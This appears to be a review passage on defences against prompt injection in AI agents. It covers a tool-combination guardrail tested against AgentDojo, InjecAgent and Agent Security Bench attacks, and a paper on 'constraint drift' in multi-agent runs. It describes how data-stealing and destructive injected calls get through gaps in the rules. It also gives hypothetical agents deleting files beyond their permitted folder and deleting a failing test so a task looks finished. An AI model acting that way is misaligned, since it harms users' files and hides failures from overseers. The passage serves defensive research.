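
Muruaga reduces the number of combinations by grouping tools into types of action. The 32 tools in AgentDojo's office environment make 496 pairs and 4,960 triples, while his eight types make 28 pairs and 56 triples. He forbids seven pairs and eight longer sequences. The policy writer starts with outcomes to prevent, such as a leak, and lists the combinations that could cause them. Adding a hundred harmless tools may therefore require no new rules, but somebody has to recognise that they are harmless.

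Omitting a single pair from the list can let many attacks through. On InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test attacks, the full list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9% of them succeeded when Muruaga removed one pair. Even the full list failed to block 60.4% of the other 510 attacks, because these needed only one harmful action.

Putting a tool in the wrong group has a similar effect. In Agent Security Bench, two kinds of tool that send data out were labeled as writing tools. The existing rule against combining reading with sending data out therefore didn't apply to them, and 60 of 200 stealthy attacks succeeded.

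### Inserting the attack directly

Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* gives the rule of thumb that an attacker with a prompt injection can make an agent do anything its user could. Muruaga tested his guardrail under roughly this assumption. He ran AgentDojo with Claude Haiku 4.5 and inserted the attacker's tool call himself after the agent's first legitimate one, so the guardrail always had an attack to block.

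The test covered 609 pairs of a user task and an attack. With the guardrail, no attacks that tried to send data or money out succeeded, compared with 75% to 100% without it, depending on the environment. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks, such as deleting files, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that altered things such as calendars and scheduled payments.

Eighteen attacks (3.0%) succeeded. In 14 of them, the attacker's action had the same type as one the user's task needed. Twelve of these attacks created calendar events and two changed scheduled payments, all of which the guardrail classed as writing. In the other four, the agent was able to delete a file after reading something because the list didn't forbid reading and deleting together.

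Muruaga says that neither cause is a core limitation. Adding the missing pair would stop those four deletions, but it would also stop an agent from looking up the largest file and deleting it for the user, unless the owner allowed the pair for that task. The other 14 failures are harder to dismiss because they come from the grouping that keeps the list short. Splitting "write" into smaller types would separate more attacks from legitimate work but create more combinations to consider.

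The guardrail also reduced the share of user tasks completed, by 13.9 percentage points across 949 attacked cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved actions that needed approval. In Muruaga's comparison with an older version of Progent, using handwritten policies, agents completed similar shares of banking and office tasks under the two guardrails. The AgentDojo results therefore give little evidence that rules on combinations let agents complete more tasks than Progent's rules on individual calls.

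The test with the inserted call also doesn't include an attacker who mixes harmful and legitimate calls over many turns or learns from refusals, as Muruaga notes. Nor does it test handing work to sub-agents. The evidence for how the system handles sub-agents is 99 scripted scenarios with chains of two to eight steps, all of which gave the expected result. Muruaga works alone and designed both the system and these scenarios, so an outside test would be more convincing.

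### Do constraints wear away between agents?

*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety rules can stop governing what agents do partway through a run, a problem it calls constraint drift. For example, a user might tell a coding agent not to delete anything outside one folder. The agent summarises its instructions for a second agent as "clean up irrelevant files", and the second agent deletes files elsewhere. Permissions can drift too, as when a sub-agent that should only inspect a system starts to edit it. An agent might also delete a failing test because deleting it makes the task look finished.

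Their remedy is to store each rule outside the agents, with a version number, an expiry time and a signature. A program checks every critical action against the current version, so a bad summary can't change the rule. Li and colleagues concede that this won't work for every instruction. For example, "Be careful with this data" doesn't specify what to block, so a person may still have to judge such cases.

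The argument is plausible, but the paper's own evidence is much narrower. Li and colleagues replayed 4,979 recorded runs from AgentLeak, a test set about private information in groups of agents, and checked three places where it could leak:

| Check | Leaks in final answers | Leaks in messages between agents | Leaks in shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 68.8% | 46.7% |
| Final answers only | 2.9% | 68.8% | 46.7% |
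| All three places | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.7% |

A filter on the final answer misses most of these leaks. But the figures don't show that the agents followed a rule at first and stopped later, since they may have ignored it from the first message. To measure drift, researchers would have to track the same rule through a run and find where it stopped affecting the agents' actions.

The replay also didn't test delegation or live agents. In a second replay, Li and colleagues found that a strict policy eliminated forbidden leaks but also removed all the permitted information from the final answers. A finer-grained policy kept all the permitted information, but forbidden leaks occurred in 1.7% of runs.
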